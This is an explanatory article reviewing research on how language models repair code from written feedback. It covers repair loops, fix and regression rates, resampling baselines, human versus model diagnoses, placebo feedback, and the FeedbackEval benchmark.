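# How the quality of natural-language feedback limits code repair by language models

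## How does a language model repair code from written feedback?

A language model repairs code when it revises a faulty program after receiving feedback on what is wrong with it. The feedback may come from a compiler, a test run, a person or another model, and it ranges from a bare error message to several paragraphs of explanation. Natural-language feedback is a comment in ordinary words. The coder is the model that writes the program and usually also revises it. A critic is a model that comments on the program. A reviewer is any person or model that inspects a program and then comments on it, accepts or rejects it, or rewrites it.

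Code repair from written feedback matters to software engineering, and to AI safety as a form of scalable oversight. Scalable oversight means methods that help people, or weaker models, correctly judge the work of more capable models. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) calls its method a weak version of this, since the overseer only has to evaluate programs, not write them.

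### The repair loop

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that fits most later work. A user supplies a specification, which consists of a task description and unit tests. The tests run the program on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The coder, a language model, writes a program. If the program fails any test, the coder gets execution feedback, meaning an error message or an input that produced the wrong output. This feedback gives little hint of the cause, so a model or a person writes a diagnosis, which explains in words what is wrong with the program and why. The coder then uses the specification, the faulty program, the execution feedback and the diagnosis to write a revised program, which is tested again.

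When the model that wrote the program also writes the diagnosis, the procedure is called self-repair. The model often produces the diagnosis and the revised program in a single response. Olausson and colleagues still treat them as separate steps, because an experimenter can then change the source of the diagnosis and keep everything else the same.

Chen and colleagues give an example from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a collection of 974 exercises for entry-level programmers. The task is to write a function that returns the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The faulty program sorts the list and adds up the first three entries. Given −5, 0, 1, 2 and 3, it would return −4, but the right answer is 6. A human reviewer points out that the code sums the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive ones, and adds, "It needs to disregard negatives and 0."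 The revised program differs only by one new line, which drops every entry that is not greater than zero before sorting.

The faulty program passes the sample test in the task description. The sample list (10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7) contains only positive numbers, so its three smallest numbers are also its three smallest positive numbers, and the sum is 37 either way. A coder that checked its work against this test alone would have had no reason to revise the program.

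### Noticing, explaining, revising

Repairing this program required noticing that it was wrong, finding the fault and explaining it. The coder then had to turn the explanation into an edit. A person or model can have one of these skills without the others, and a repair can fail at any of these steps.

Noticing that a program is wrong can be hard because the tests a coder can see are often incomplete. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, collected 488 failing programs from three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 212 passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones. A repair loop that starts only when a visible test fails would leave these 212 programs unchanged. Finding their errors requires better tests or a reviewer who checks the code against the specification.

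A model may also correctly judge a solution wrong without offering any constructive analysis of it, which is the starting premise of *RealCritic* (2025), a benchmark for critics. On reasoning tasks outside programming, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that the models of the time struggled to find a logical mistake but could often correct it once told where it was. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports an even weaker link between recognising and correcting errors in school mathematics. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong answers as wrong and corrected 26.8% of them, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. This evidence is thin because the models are old and Li measured recognition only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored perfectly.

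*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for coding over several turns, separates feedback that locates a fault from guidance on how to fix it. A compiler locates only syntax and type errors, and tests locate failures only where they have coverage. Neither suggests a fix, whereas an expert's comment can both locate the fault and explain how to fix it.

Recent coding agents, which search a code base on their own, seem to gain little from being told only where a bug is. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave agents built on three 2026 models the output of six tools that predict bug locations. The agents reached the relevant code sooner, but the share of bugs they repaired fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, with changes ranging from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points. A description of the bug's cause could raise repair success above what correct locations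 alone achieved, which is some evidence that the cause is a more useful part of a diagnosis than the location.

A model may fail to use even a good diagnosis. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a critic with access to the correct answers comment on a model's wrong answers for up to ten rounds. The tasks covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, and the models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached had it used all the feedback. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% short. The researchers sorted the errors that persisted and found that most came from a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and fewer from faults in the feedback. Models may respond differently to feedback on code, but a failed repair does not by itself prove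 that the diagnosis was bad.

### Solution leakage

A repair can succeed even if the diagnosis was poor, because the feedback may contain corrected code that the coder only has to copy. This is called solution leakage, and it is a risk in any experiment whose critic has seen the right answer.

Han and colleagues checked whether their simulated expert's comments gave away the reference solution. The expert, GPT-4o, compared the faulty program with that solution before commenting. GPT-4 as coder solved 46.0% of the tasks with no feedback, 70.0% after one round of expert comments, and 97.9% when it received the reference solution itself. The gap between the last two figures suggests that the comments did not simply copy the solution. The evidence is weaker with GPT-4o as coder, which solved 50.8%, 68.5% and 79.7% under the same conditions. Han and colleagues also searched the comments for direct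 mentions of the reference code and found them in 2.5% of comments written by GPT-4o, compared with 51.1% of those written by GPT-4. Neither check would detect comments that paraphrased the solution in plain English.

Other researchers try to keep the solution out of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues mask the final answer wherever it appears in the feedback, and Olausson and colleagues designed their experiment so that GPT-4's feedback contained no blocks of code. No precaution fully solves the problem, because on a small task the explanation is nearly the same as the solution. For example, "Disregard negatives and 0" translates almost directly into a line of Python.

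### What a round of review does to the pass rate

The usual measure of success is the pass rate, the share of tasks whose program passes all the tests. When a coder may make several attempts, researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes. They normally estimate it by drawing n programs for a task, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c correct ones:

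pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k programs chosen at random include no correct one. With 2 correct programs out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. The final pass@k is the average over tasks.

A single pass rate before and after review hides what the review did, since it may repair some programs and break others. Two further quantities separate the effects. The fix rate f is the share of wrong programs that become correct after review. The regression rate r is the share of correct programs that become wrong. If a coder starts at pass rate p, then a fraction 1 − r of its correct programs survive and a fraction f of its wrong ones recover, so the new pass rate is

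p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a fraction p of programs pass their tests before review, and review leads the model to fix a fraction f of the failing programs and break a fraction r of the passing ones. Review then raises the pass rate only if the gains, (1 − p)f, exceed the losses, pr, which happens when p is below f/(f + r).

Suppose a reviewer repairs 30% of wrong programs (f = 0.30) and breaks 5% of correct ones (r = 0.05). After one round of review, a coder with 50% accuracy rises to 62.5%. A coder with 90% accuracy falls to 88.5%, because it has nine correct programs that could be broken for every wrong one that could be repaired. The break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%. Two more rounds at the same rates move both coders closer to that value, the weaker one to 70.6% and then 75.9%, and the stronger one to 87.5% and then 86.9%. The accuracy that repeated review approaches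 depends only on f and r.

This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply it to code in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* before training their own critic. Their simulations use a "weak" critic with f = 0.15 and r = 0.30, and a "strong" one with f = 0.30 and r = 0.10. With unlimited rounds of review, the formula gives 33% for the weak critic and 75% for the strong one.

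Measured data show the same effect of starting accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tracked how models revise their own answers on tasks other than code. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its correct answers wrong. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because it started at only 17.4%. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its correct answers wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points from a starting level of 89%. Some studies report the answers made wrong as a share of all answers, rather than of those that were correct at first, so rates from different studies may not be directly comparable. The smaller model made 44 correct answers wrong, which is 19.1% of its initially correct answers but only 3.3% of all its answers.

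The formula assumes that f and r are constant. They seem roughly constant across rounds, at least when a model revises without outside help. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated both rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models on eight datasets, one of them a set of Python exercises, and the predictions were close to the measured accuracy.

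The assumption is less reliable across coders. A strong coder has already avoided the easy mistakes, so those that remain may be harder to fix. Li's most accurate model corrected 5 of its 30 errors, a lower share than the weaker models did, though 30 errors are too few to be sure. If f falls as coders improve, the break-even point also falls, and is 67% at f = 0.10 and r = 0.05. The wording of the request matters too. Zhang held the first answers fixed, varied only the instruction to revise, and found that more forceful demands for a change increased harm more than they increased recovery.

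If a complete test suite is available and the loop stops at the first program that passes, no correct program goes to a reviewer. The regression rate r is then zero, and the pass rate cannot fall. The regression rate becomes important when tests are incomplete or missing and someone has to read the code to decide whether it is correct.

### The resampling baseline

Even with r at zero, a rising pass rate does not show that the feedback helped. Language models sample their output at random, so a coder that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without feedback. Chen and colleagues note that a revised program may pass the tests because the coder ignored the comment and found a quite different solution. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, adds that repair prompts often combine the failing code, the test results and the instruction to retry, which makes it hard to attribute an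 improvement to any one of them.

The remedy is to compare repair with a resampling baseline, which is the pass rate the coder reaches when it uses the same budget to write new programs from scratch. In the Markov chain of Xie and colleagues, independent resampling is the special case f = 1 − r, where the next program is equally likely to be correct whether or not the present one is. A fix rate of 30% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often a fresh attempt at the same failed tasks would have succeeded. If fresh attempts would also have succeeded 30% of the time, the diagnosis did not improve the fix rate.

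Olausson and colleagues match the budgets by counting programs. For example, they compare ten initial programs with one repair each, which make 20 programs in total, with pass@20 for the coder without repair. Because writing a diagnosis also takes computation, they repeat the comparison by counting all the tokens (the word fragments that a model generates).

Repairing a program can be less effective than writing a new one. Jha took 177 failed programs in which an unusually thorough test suite had identified suspect lines, and gave each method 16 attempts per program. Fresh programs succeeded in 10.1% of attempts, and edits confined to the suspect lines in 4.4%. The edits used about 22 tokens, compared with 371 for fresh programs, but all 16 edits together solved only 6.8% of the tasks, fewer than a single fresh attempt. In nearly half the cases, the coder had written the deleted lines back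 in. Jha's coders received a location but no explanation, so the result doesn't show how repair from a written diagnosis would compare with writing a fresh program.

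## What happens when only the author of the diagnosis changes?

To find out how much a repair depends on the diagnosis, Olausson and colleagues kept the model that repaired the code the same and changed who wrote the diagnosis. They used Code Llama 13B, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are several generations behind those of late 2026. Their pass rates are a poor guide to how current models perform, but the experimental design would work with any model.

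*Demystifying GPT Self-Repair for Code Generation* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested only the two OpenAI models. The 2024 version, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, added Code Llama and a second set of tasks. All the tasks are self-contained Python problems with unit tests. The researchers drew 300 of them from APPS, a collection of programming challenges, in the same proportions as its full test set: 60 introductory problems, 180 at job-interview level and 60 from competitions. The added set, HumanEval, has 164 shorter problems, most of which GPT-3.5 could already solve.

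### Repair trees and pass@t

Each run forms what Olausson and colleagues call a repair tree. The root is the specification. From it the coder writes n_p first drafts, independently of one another. Each draft that fails its tests receives n_f diagnoses, and for each diagnosis the coder writes n_r revised programs. If every draft fails, the tree contains

n_p + n_p × n_f × n_r

programs. The run succeeds if at least one of them passes all the tests. Two drafts with ten repairs each make 22 programs, so their resampling baseline is pass@22.

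To count tokens instead of programs, the 2023 version of the study used a measure called pass@t. For a repair tree T of a given shape,

pass@t = E[T contains a passing program], at t = E[number of tokens in T]

where E is the average over tasks and over randomly generated trees. A researcher chooses k in advance, but t is a measured quantity. One picks a shape, such as ten drafts with one repair each, and measures how often trees of that shape succeed and how many tokens they use on average. The two averages give one point on a graph. If it lies above the curve for fresh programs, repair was worth its tokens.

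The ICLR version moved pass@t to an appendix, where it showed the same broad trends as pass@k. In that appendix, the researchers also simulated a user who works through the tree one program at a time, debugging each draft for a while before starting over. Self-repair helped somewhat less in that setting, especially where the coder already had a high pass rate.

Generating new trees for every shape would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers built one large tree per task, with 50 drafts and up to 25 repairs for each failing draft. For each shape they tested, they drew 1,000 smaller trees at random from the large one. They acknowledge that reusing the same programs can create statistical artefacts, and they kept the smaller trees well below the size of the large one to limit the problem.

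### The coder diagnoses its own programs

GPT-4's gain from self-repair on APPS was small and depended on how the budget was split between drafts and repairs. With ten drafts and one repair each, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of the resampling baseline. With two drafts and ten repairs each, it was 0.97 times the baseline, so discarding the failures and starting again would have worked better. Across the settings, adding drafts improved results relative to the baseline. Adding repairs to the same drafts helped very little at large budgets and lowered the pass rate at small ones.

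The researchers think more drafts help because they raise the chance that at least one is close enough to a correct program to repair. Ten repairs of a draft built on the wrong idea may all inherit that idea. When the researchers counted tokens instead of programs, the best result came from 25 drafts with one repair each, which raised GPT-4's pass rate from 65% to 71%.

On APPS, the weaker models, Code Llama and GPT-3.5, mostly matched their baselines or fell below them when using self-repair, with perhaps a marginal improvement at the largest budgets. Both gained on HumanEval. Easier tasks alone do not explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 had about the same baseline on the introductory APPS tasks as on HumanEval, yet self-repair helped it only on HumanEval. Within APPS, the two GPT models seemed to benefit more on harder tasks, while Code Llama seemed to benefit less. The researchers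 suggest that ambiguous specifications and uninformative tests may contribute, but they leave the question open.

Later comparisons of self-repair with resampling also conflict. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found that sampling new programs worked better than self-repair for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, found that self-repair matched or beat resampling for three of four models from 2024 and 2025.

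### A stronger model writes the diagnosis

If weak diagnoses were holding the weaker coders back, better diagnoses should help those same coders. The researchers gave Code Llama diagnoses written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and gave GPT-3.5 diagnoses written by GPT-4. The weaker model still wrote all the drafts and repairs.

The prompt limited the explanation to two or three sentences, with no code, and included a worked example. In the APPS example, a program that lists the palindromes within a longer number wrongly includes 00. The model diagnosis explains that the task excludes numbers that start or end with a zero and recommends checking the first and last digits.

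On APPS, both weaker models solved more tasks when the stronger model diagnosed their errors than when they diagnosed their own errors or sampled new programs instead. At a budget of 7,000 tokens, GPT-3.5 solved 54% of the tasks with GPT-4's diagnoses, compared with 50% by sampling new programs.

The fix rates isolate the effect better because they leave out tasks that a first draft had already solved. In this table, the fix rate is the share of all sampled repairs that passed the tests.

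| Coder | Author of the diagnosis | Fix rate on APPS | Fix rate on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | Code Llama | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-3.5 | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Code Llama | GPT-4 | not tested | 39.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 4.7% | 22.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 11.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 10.8% | 49.6% |

On HumanEval, Code Llama's repairs succeeded more than four times as often with GPT-4's diagnoses as with its own, so it could evidently fix many bugs that it could not diagnose. On APPS, GPT-4's diagnoses more than doubled GPT-3.5's fix rate at every level of difficulty: from 13.7% to 29.1% on introductory tasks, 4.2% to 11.2% on interview tasks and 1.5% to 3.3% on competition tasks.

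Code Llama's fix rate on APPS doubled as well, but only to 2.2%. The experiment does not show whether GPT-3.5's diagnoses were still poor on these tasks or Code Llama could not use them.

In the APPS column, each model was repairing its own failures, and GPT-4's were probably harder to fix. The column therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 repairs code as well as GPT-4 once it has GPT-4's diagnoses. On the competition tasks, GPT-4 repaired 8.6% of its own failures, well above the 3.3% that GPT-3.5 repaired with GPT-4's diagnoses.

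The prompt format changed along with the author of the diagnosis. In self-repair, the model wrote the diagnosis and the revised program in a single response, but when a different model wrote the diagnosis, the two steps needed separate prompts. The new format could explain some of the difference, although it is hard to see how format alone would quadruple a fix rate.

GPT-4 also produced more working programs by writing the code itself than by serving only as a critic. At 7,000 tokens, fresh programs from GPT-4 solved 66% of the APPS tasks, compared with 54% for GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's diagnoses. The pairing is still informative because it locates a weakness in GPT-3.5.

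### Programmers write the diagnosis

GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study, so the researchers turned to people for better diagnoses of its programs. They recruited 15 graduate students and one professional machine-learning engineer, who each spent about an hour.

The researchers chose 20 APPS tasks and two failing GPT-4 programs for each, 40 programs in total. Each participant received five programs from different tasks, chosen to suit their experience, and explained in their own words what each program was doing wrong. Two people diagnosed each program, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each diagnosis. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote 25 repairs for each of two diagnoses of its own per program. The researchers had taken these diagnoses from earlier runs and removed the code.

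Human diagnoses led to a passing program in 52.6% of repairs (1,052 of 2,000), compared with 33.3% (666 of 2,000) for GPT-4's own diagnoses. The success rate with human diagnoses was 1.58 times the rate with GPT-4's.

| Difficulty | Number of tasks | Repairs passing with GPT-4's diagnoses | Repairs passing with human diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14 | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 3 | 19.3% | 45.7% |
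| Competition | 3 | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 20 | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Olausson and colleagues interpret their results by difficulty as a sign that GPT-4's diagnoses fall further behind human ones as tasks get harder. The ratio of the repair success rate with human diagnoses to the rate with GPT-4's rises from about 1.5 on introductory tasks to 4 on competition tasks. However, the two harder levels contain only three tasks each, and 39 of the 44 passing repairs from human diagnoses on competition tasks came from a single task.

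The researchers favoured easy tasks to save the participants time, which affects the overall figures. Weighting the success rates by the mix of difficulties in the full APPS test set would give averages of about 21% for GPT-4's diagnoses and 43% for human ones. This estimate is very rough because it gives most of the weight to three interview tasks.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Human diagnoses produced more passing repairs than GPT-4's on 14 of the 20 tasks, fewer on two, and the same number on four. If neither source were better, a split at least this uneven among the 16 untied tasks would occur by chance in about one in 240 studies. The size of the gap depends heavily on a few tasks, with two of them supplying 147 of the 386 additional passing repairs.

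One of those two tasks is to count the ways n people can form two circles of equal size. The answer is n! divided by 2 × (n/2)². One of GPT-4's programs divided by an extra factor of n. For two people, it computed 2/4 and rounded down to 0, when the right answer is 1. Both of GPT-4's diagnoses blamed the rounding, and none of the 50 repairs based on them passed. Both participants, who had GPT-4's two mistaken explanations in front of them when they wrote their own, noticed the extra division. All 50 repairs based on their diagnoses passed.

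### Why the human diagnoses worked better

The researchers read all 160 diagnoses and marked 32 of GPT-4's 80 and 7 of the 80 human ones as obviously inaccurate. In one task, a program has to name the candidate with the most votes, but GPT-4's code required more than half of all votes. GPT-4's diagnosis recommended accepting exactly half as well, but the code would still reject a winner with less than half.

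People made mistakes of this kind too. One participant noticed that a program searching for a minimum had the wrong starting value, but proposed replacing it with negative infinity. No value could be lower, so the program would always have returned negative infinity.

The difference in accuracy could explain most of the gap in repairs. If obviously inaccurate diagnoses never led to a passing program, GPT-4's 666 passing repairs would all have come from its other 48 diagnoses, a success rate of 55.5%. The 1,052 passing repairs from human diagnoses would have come from the other 73, a rate of 57.6%. This assumption is too strong, because a coder can ignore bad advice and find the fix anyway. Relaxing it would probably widen the gap between the two rates.

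Olausson and colleagues also say the participants were better than GPT-4 at suggesting large changes, such as switching to a different algorithm, but the evidence is weak. People suggested a large change in 23 of 80 diagnoses and GPT-4 in 18 of 80. Among the diagnoses that looked correct, the shares were almost equal, at 29% for people and 27% for GPT-4.

Seven of the human diagnoses expressed doubt, with phrases such as "it appears". None of GPT-4's did, although 32 of its diagnoses were plainly wrong, so a reader could not have told from the wording which ones to distrust. The researchers list the expression of uncertainty as a further reason why human feedback led to better repairs, but seven diagnoses are too few to establish that.

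The participants also worked under better conditions. They were allowed to run and debug the code, search online, and write as much as they liked. GPT-4 had the error message and a limit of two or three sentences. The participants also saw both of GPT-4's diagnoses and could use them. The 52.6% therefore measures what people achieved with tools and GPT-4's suggestions, which may have helped them on some programs and misled them on others.

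### Is feedback the bottleneck?

Olausson and colleagues concluded that feedback is the bottleneck in self-repair. They presented this as an observation in the 2023 version of their paper, but in the abstract of the ICLR version they call it a hypothesis, which fits the evidence better.

Another possible explanation is that the human diagnoses leaked the solution. The researchers checked and found blocks of code or pseudocode in only 2 of the 80. In one of these, a participant had supplied the missing lines of a program that counts the days until Sunday.

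The check did not count single-line expressions, which can still reveal the answer. Another task asks how many citations a journal must buy to reach an average of I over A articles, when averages are rounded up. The answer is A × (I − 1) + 1. For one of the faulty programs, both participants who diagnosed it wrote out this formula, and 42 of the 50 repairs passed. GPT-4 could also write formulas, and one of its diagnoses of the same program contained a wrong one. This leakage therefore doesn't make the comparison unfair, but some of the successful repairs involved copying an answer.

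The effective sample is also smaller than 2,000 repairs per source. Repairs based on the same diagnosis tended to succeed or fail together, so the 25 repairs from each diagnosis are closer to one observation than to 25. Of the 80 human diagnoses, 28 led to no passing repairs, 38 led to at least 20, and only 14 fell in between.

This clustering is evidence that the content of a diagnosis matters. One program had to compute the two missing corners of a square and had the wrong signs in its formulas for both coordinates. The same coder attempted every repair of this program, so only the diagnosis varied. All 25 repairs passed when a participant said to reverse both signs, but none passed when another participant mentioned only the vertical coordinate. GPT-4's two diagnoses of the program split in the same way, with 25 passing repairs for one and none for the other.

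In other cases a good diagnosis was not enough. One program had to find the fastest journey through a series of cities, each with its own fuel supply, but it did not add the fuel collected on arrival. One participant described this omission correctly, yet none of the 25 repairs passed. Another described it and also stated what the program should add, and 10 repairs passed. GPT-4's two diagnoses, both vague remarks about time and waiting, led to 7 and 10 passing repairs. On this program, the number of passing repairs was a poor measure of how good the diagnosis was.

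Nearly half of all repairs based on human diagnoses failed. For 10 of the 40 programs, neither participant's diagnosis led to a passing repair, compared with 16 programs for GPT-4's diagnoses. In total, 28 human diagnoses never led to a passing repair in 25 attempts each, and at least 21 of these were not marked as obviously inaccurate. Some of those 21 probably contained errors that a quick reading would miss, as the diagnosis of the square program did. Others may have been correct but too hard for GPT-4 to implement.

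Jiang and colleagues found that better feedback helped on reasoning tasks, although no model made full use of it. On AIME problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy with detailed feedback from a stronger model, 26.7 points higher than with only a notice that its answer was wrong.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the original, that poor diagnoses were a major limit on self-repair for these models but the coder's ability to use a diagnosis was also a limit. Olausson and colleagues varied only the diagnosis. To show which limit mattered more, an experiment would also have to vary the model that revises the program while keeping the faulty program and the diagnosis the same.

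Their setting also made the reviewer's job easier than usual. Every experiment used the full test suite, so reviewers didn't have to detect that a program was wrong and were never given a correct one. The researchers note that real software often has incomplete specifications and few unit tests. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs without running them.

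The researchers did not record how long each human diagnosis took. At the suggested pace of five programs an hour, a diagnosis would take about 12 minutes, far longer than generating another program. The researchers say they did not intend a direct comparison between human help and self-repair, and the results cannot show whether human help is worth the time.

The human study also had no condition in which GPT-4 received no diagnosis, so it does not show how many of the 40 programs GPT-4 would have repaired from the error message alone, or how often a fresh attempt at the same tasks would have passed. Human diagnoses clearly beat GPT-4's, but some of the 33.3% success rate with GPT-4's diagnoses may not have depended on their content. İşcan and Verma later tested small models with controls for this, including feedback with no information about the fault.

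## Is it the content of the feedback that helps, or just another attempt?

When a model fixes its program after reading a diagnosis, the diagnosis may not be the reason. Olausson and colleagues' resampling baseline controls for the extra attempt, but it doesn't separate the effects of the different parts of the repair prompt, such as the failing program, the test results and the instruction to try again.

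Medical researchers use placebos to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of taking a pill. The equivalent in code repair is feedback that looks real but contains no information about the fault. Chen and colleagues created a control like this by shuffling feedback between programs, and İşcan designed an experiment around the idea.

### Placebo feedback

İşcan tested three open coding models with 0.5, 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to two standard sets of Python exercises. Each model had already written eight programs per task, and İşcan kept only the tasks on which all eight had failed. This left 290 units, each pairing one task with one model.

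For each unit, the model wrote four new programs under each of several prompts, which all contained the task and differed only in what they added to it. A unit counted as solved under a prompt if at least one of the four programs passed both the ordinary tests and a further set that no prompt included.

| Added to the task | Units solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 26 |
| Failing program, instruction to correct it, failed tests | 26 |
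| Instruction to correct the program, without the program | 23 |
| Failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failing program, instruction to correct it, placebo | 11 |
| Failing program, instruction to correct it | 8 |

The failed tests were up to six cases that the program got wrong, each with its input and expected output. The placebo replaced them with the same number of generic statements about requirements. An automatic check ensured that none of these statements named the function or revealed a test.

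Showing a model only its own failing program and asking for a correction gave the worst result. Fresh attempts solved 25 units that this prompt missed and missed 7 that it solved, a net gain of 18. Adding the failed tests to the prompt gave the same net gain, solving 21 units that the program alone missed and missing 3 that it solved.

The failed tests also beat the placebo on 22 units and lost on 7, a net gain of 15. If their content made no difference, a split this favourable to them would occur by chance about once in 250 experiments. This is good evidence that the models used the information in the tests and did not simply respond to a longer or more structured prompt.

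However, models shown both the failing program and the failed tests did no better than when they started again with neither, so the tests only made up for the harm done by showing the program. The two approaches solved largely different units, and each solved 20 that the other didn't. This doesn't show that they suit different tasks, because two runs of fresh attempts might overlap just as little when each solves only 9% of units.

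İşcan suggests that a failing program may anchor the model, so it keeps writing variations on the same mistake. The instruction alone did no detectable harm, which points to the program as the cause. But including the program also tripled the length of the prompt, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the program's content from that of the added length. Anchoring would not explain why the failed tests alone also did worse than fresh attempts, although that gap is small enough to be chance.

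### How far the placebo result extends

The advantage of real test results over the placebo reversed in a second sample of 60 units that İşcan had set aside. Three units were solved with the placebo but not with the failed tests, and one was solved with the failed tests but not with the placebo. Four units are too few to overturn the main result, but they don't confirm it.

A follow-up experiment gives stronger reason to doubt that the content of the feedback helps. In the main data, failed tests seemed to help most when the model's best earlier program had already passed at least a third of the ordinary tests. On the 109 units of this kind, models shown the program and its failed tests solved a net 10 more than they did with fresh attempts. When İşcan ran a new experiment on 69 such units, the advantage was 6 units over fresh attempts, which could be chance, and only 1 over the placebo.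 If the content mattered much to these models, the effect should have shown up here, where the programs were closest to correct.

All the models were tiny by current standards, and the sample contained only tasks that they had failed eight times. The feedback gave execution results but no diagnosis. The experiment therefore shows that a repair loop is sometimes no better than starting again, but it didn't test whether a good explanation would have helped.

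### When "the code is wrong" beats a written comment

*FeedbackEval* is a benchmark that compares written comments with other kinds of feedback on the same faulty programs. Its first version, from April 2025, had 394 Python tasks: 164 from HumanEval and 230 from CoderEval, a collection based on real projects. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, gave each coder one faulty program per task and one of four kinds of feedback:

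- test feedback, the output of failed tests
- compiler feedback, which actually came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code without running it
- simple feedback, a fixed message saying that the code was wrong and asking the coder to fix it
- "human" feedback, a comment in ordinary words

No human wrote the "human" feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote it in imitation of a reviewer.

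*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with two of the original five coders. Every program was faulty at the start, so the scores are fix rates after one repair attempt.

| Feedback | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, replication | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 61.7% | 60.4% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
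| Simple | 58.2% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Compiler | 55.6% | 54.1% | 58.9% | 55.9% |
| "Human", written by GPT-4o-mini | 50.1% | 50.2% | 55.8% | 56.0% |

Test feedback worked best, and the ranking held in the replication, apart from a near tie for last place when Claude was the coder. More surprisingly, comments from GPT-4o-mini were worse than a message with no information. With GPT-4o as coder, they lowered the fix rate by about 8 percentage points in the original study and 7 in the replication.

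Lalonde and colleagues reused the original faulty programs and comments, so their replication shows that the coders respond consistently to those comments, but not that new comments from another model would do as badly.

One of the benchmark's examples shows how a comment can mislead. A program called a function with too many arguments. The coder removed the extra argument in response to test output that showed the mismatch. A model's comment on the same program instead made several suggestions about encryption keys and hash functions. In response, the coder added exception handling and left the extra argument in place.

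Dai and colleagues published a larger version in February 2026, with 572 tasks and five coders. The new tasks were 178 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from issues in open-source Python projects. This version drops the label "human" and has two kinds of model-written comment, one from a critic that had seen the reference solution and one from a critic that had not. GPT-4o's scores with the second kind almost exactly match its earlier scores with "human" feedback, so the two sets of comments are probably the same, now labelled more accurately.

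Averaged over the five coders, the fix rate was 62.9% with comments from the critic that knew the solution, 57.9% with test feedback, 53.1% with the simple message and 48.8% with comments from the critic that did not know the solution. On the real bugs, the simple message and the uninformed critic's comments both had fix rates of about 43%, so uninformed comments may do harm only on easier or more artificial tasks.

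Both critics gave the coder a written comment and one attempt, so the 14-point gap between them shows that the content of a comment matters a great deal. The gap doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better diagnosis, because a critic that has seen the solution can also leak it in its comment.

The benchmark has no resampling baseline, so the success of the simple message is hard to interpret. Many of the faulty programs were correct solutions to which a tool or a model had added an error. A coder could read such a program, find the odd part and restore it without help. The programs in İşcan's experiment were the models' own failed attempts at tasks they could not solve, which may be why seeing them did more harm than good.

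Further rounds of repair also give mixed evidence about the value of an extra attempt. On the SWE-bench tasks, two more rounds raised GPT-4o's pass rate by 7.0 points with the simple message and by 7.5 with comments from the critic that knew the solution. On CoderEval, the gains were 3.6 points with the simple message and 12.7 with that critic's comments.

### The ranking in Java

Lalonde and colleagues also tried the comparison in Java. They had GPT-4o-mini insert two kinds of error into correct programs for 50 tasks, one that changed the program's behaviour and one that stopped it from compiling. GPT-4o-mini also attempted the repairs.

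For errors in behaviour, the simple message led to 43 repairs out of 50, test feedback to 41 and simulated human comments to 37. No pairwise difference was statistically significant. For errors that prevented compilation, compiler messages led to 47 repairs, the simple message to 46 and the simulated comments to 39, which was significantly worse than both alternatives.

Test feedback therefore lost its lead in Java, while the simulated comments still ranked last. The loss of that lead may have little to do with the language. The Java test tool gave terser error messages than the Python one, and GPT-4o-mini may have easily recognised errors that it had inserted itself. The same model also wrote the comments and converted the tests, so its tendencies could have affected every stage.

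### Newer coders gain more from test results

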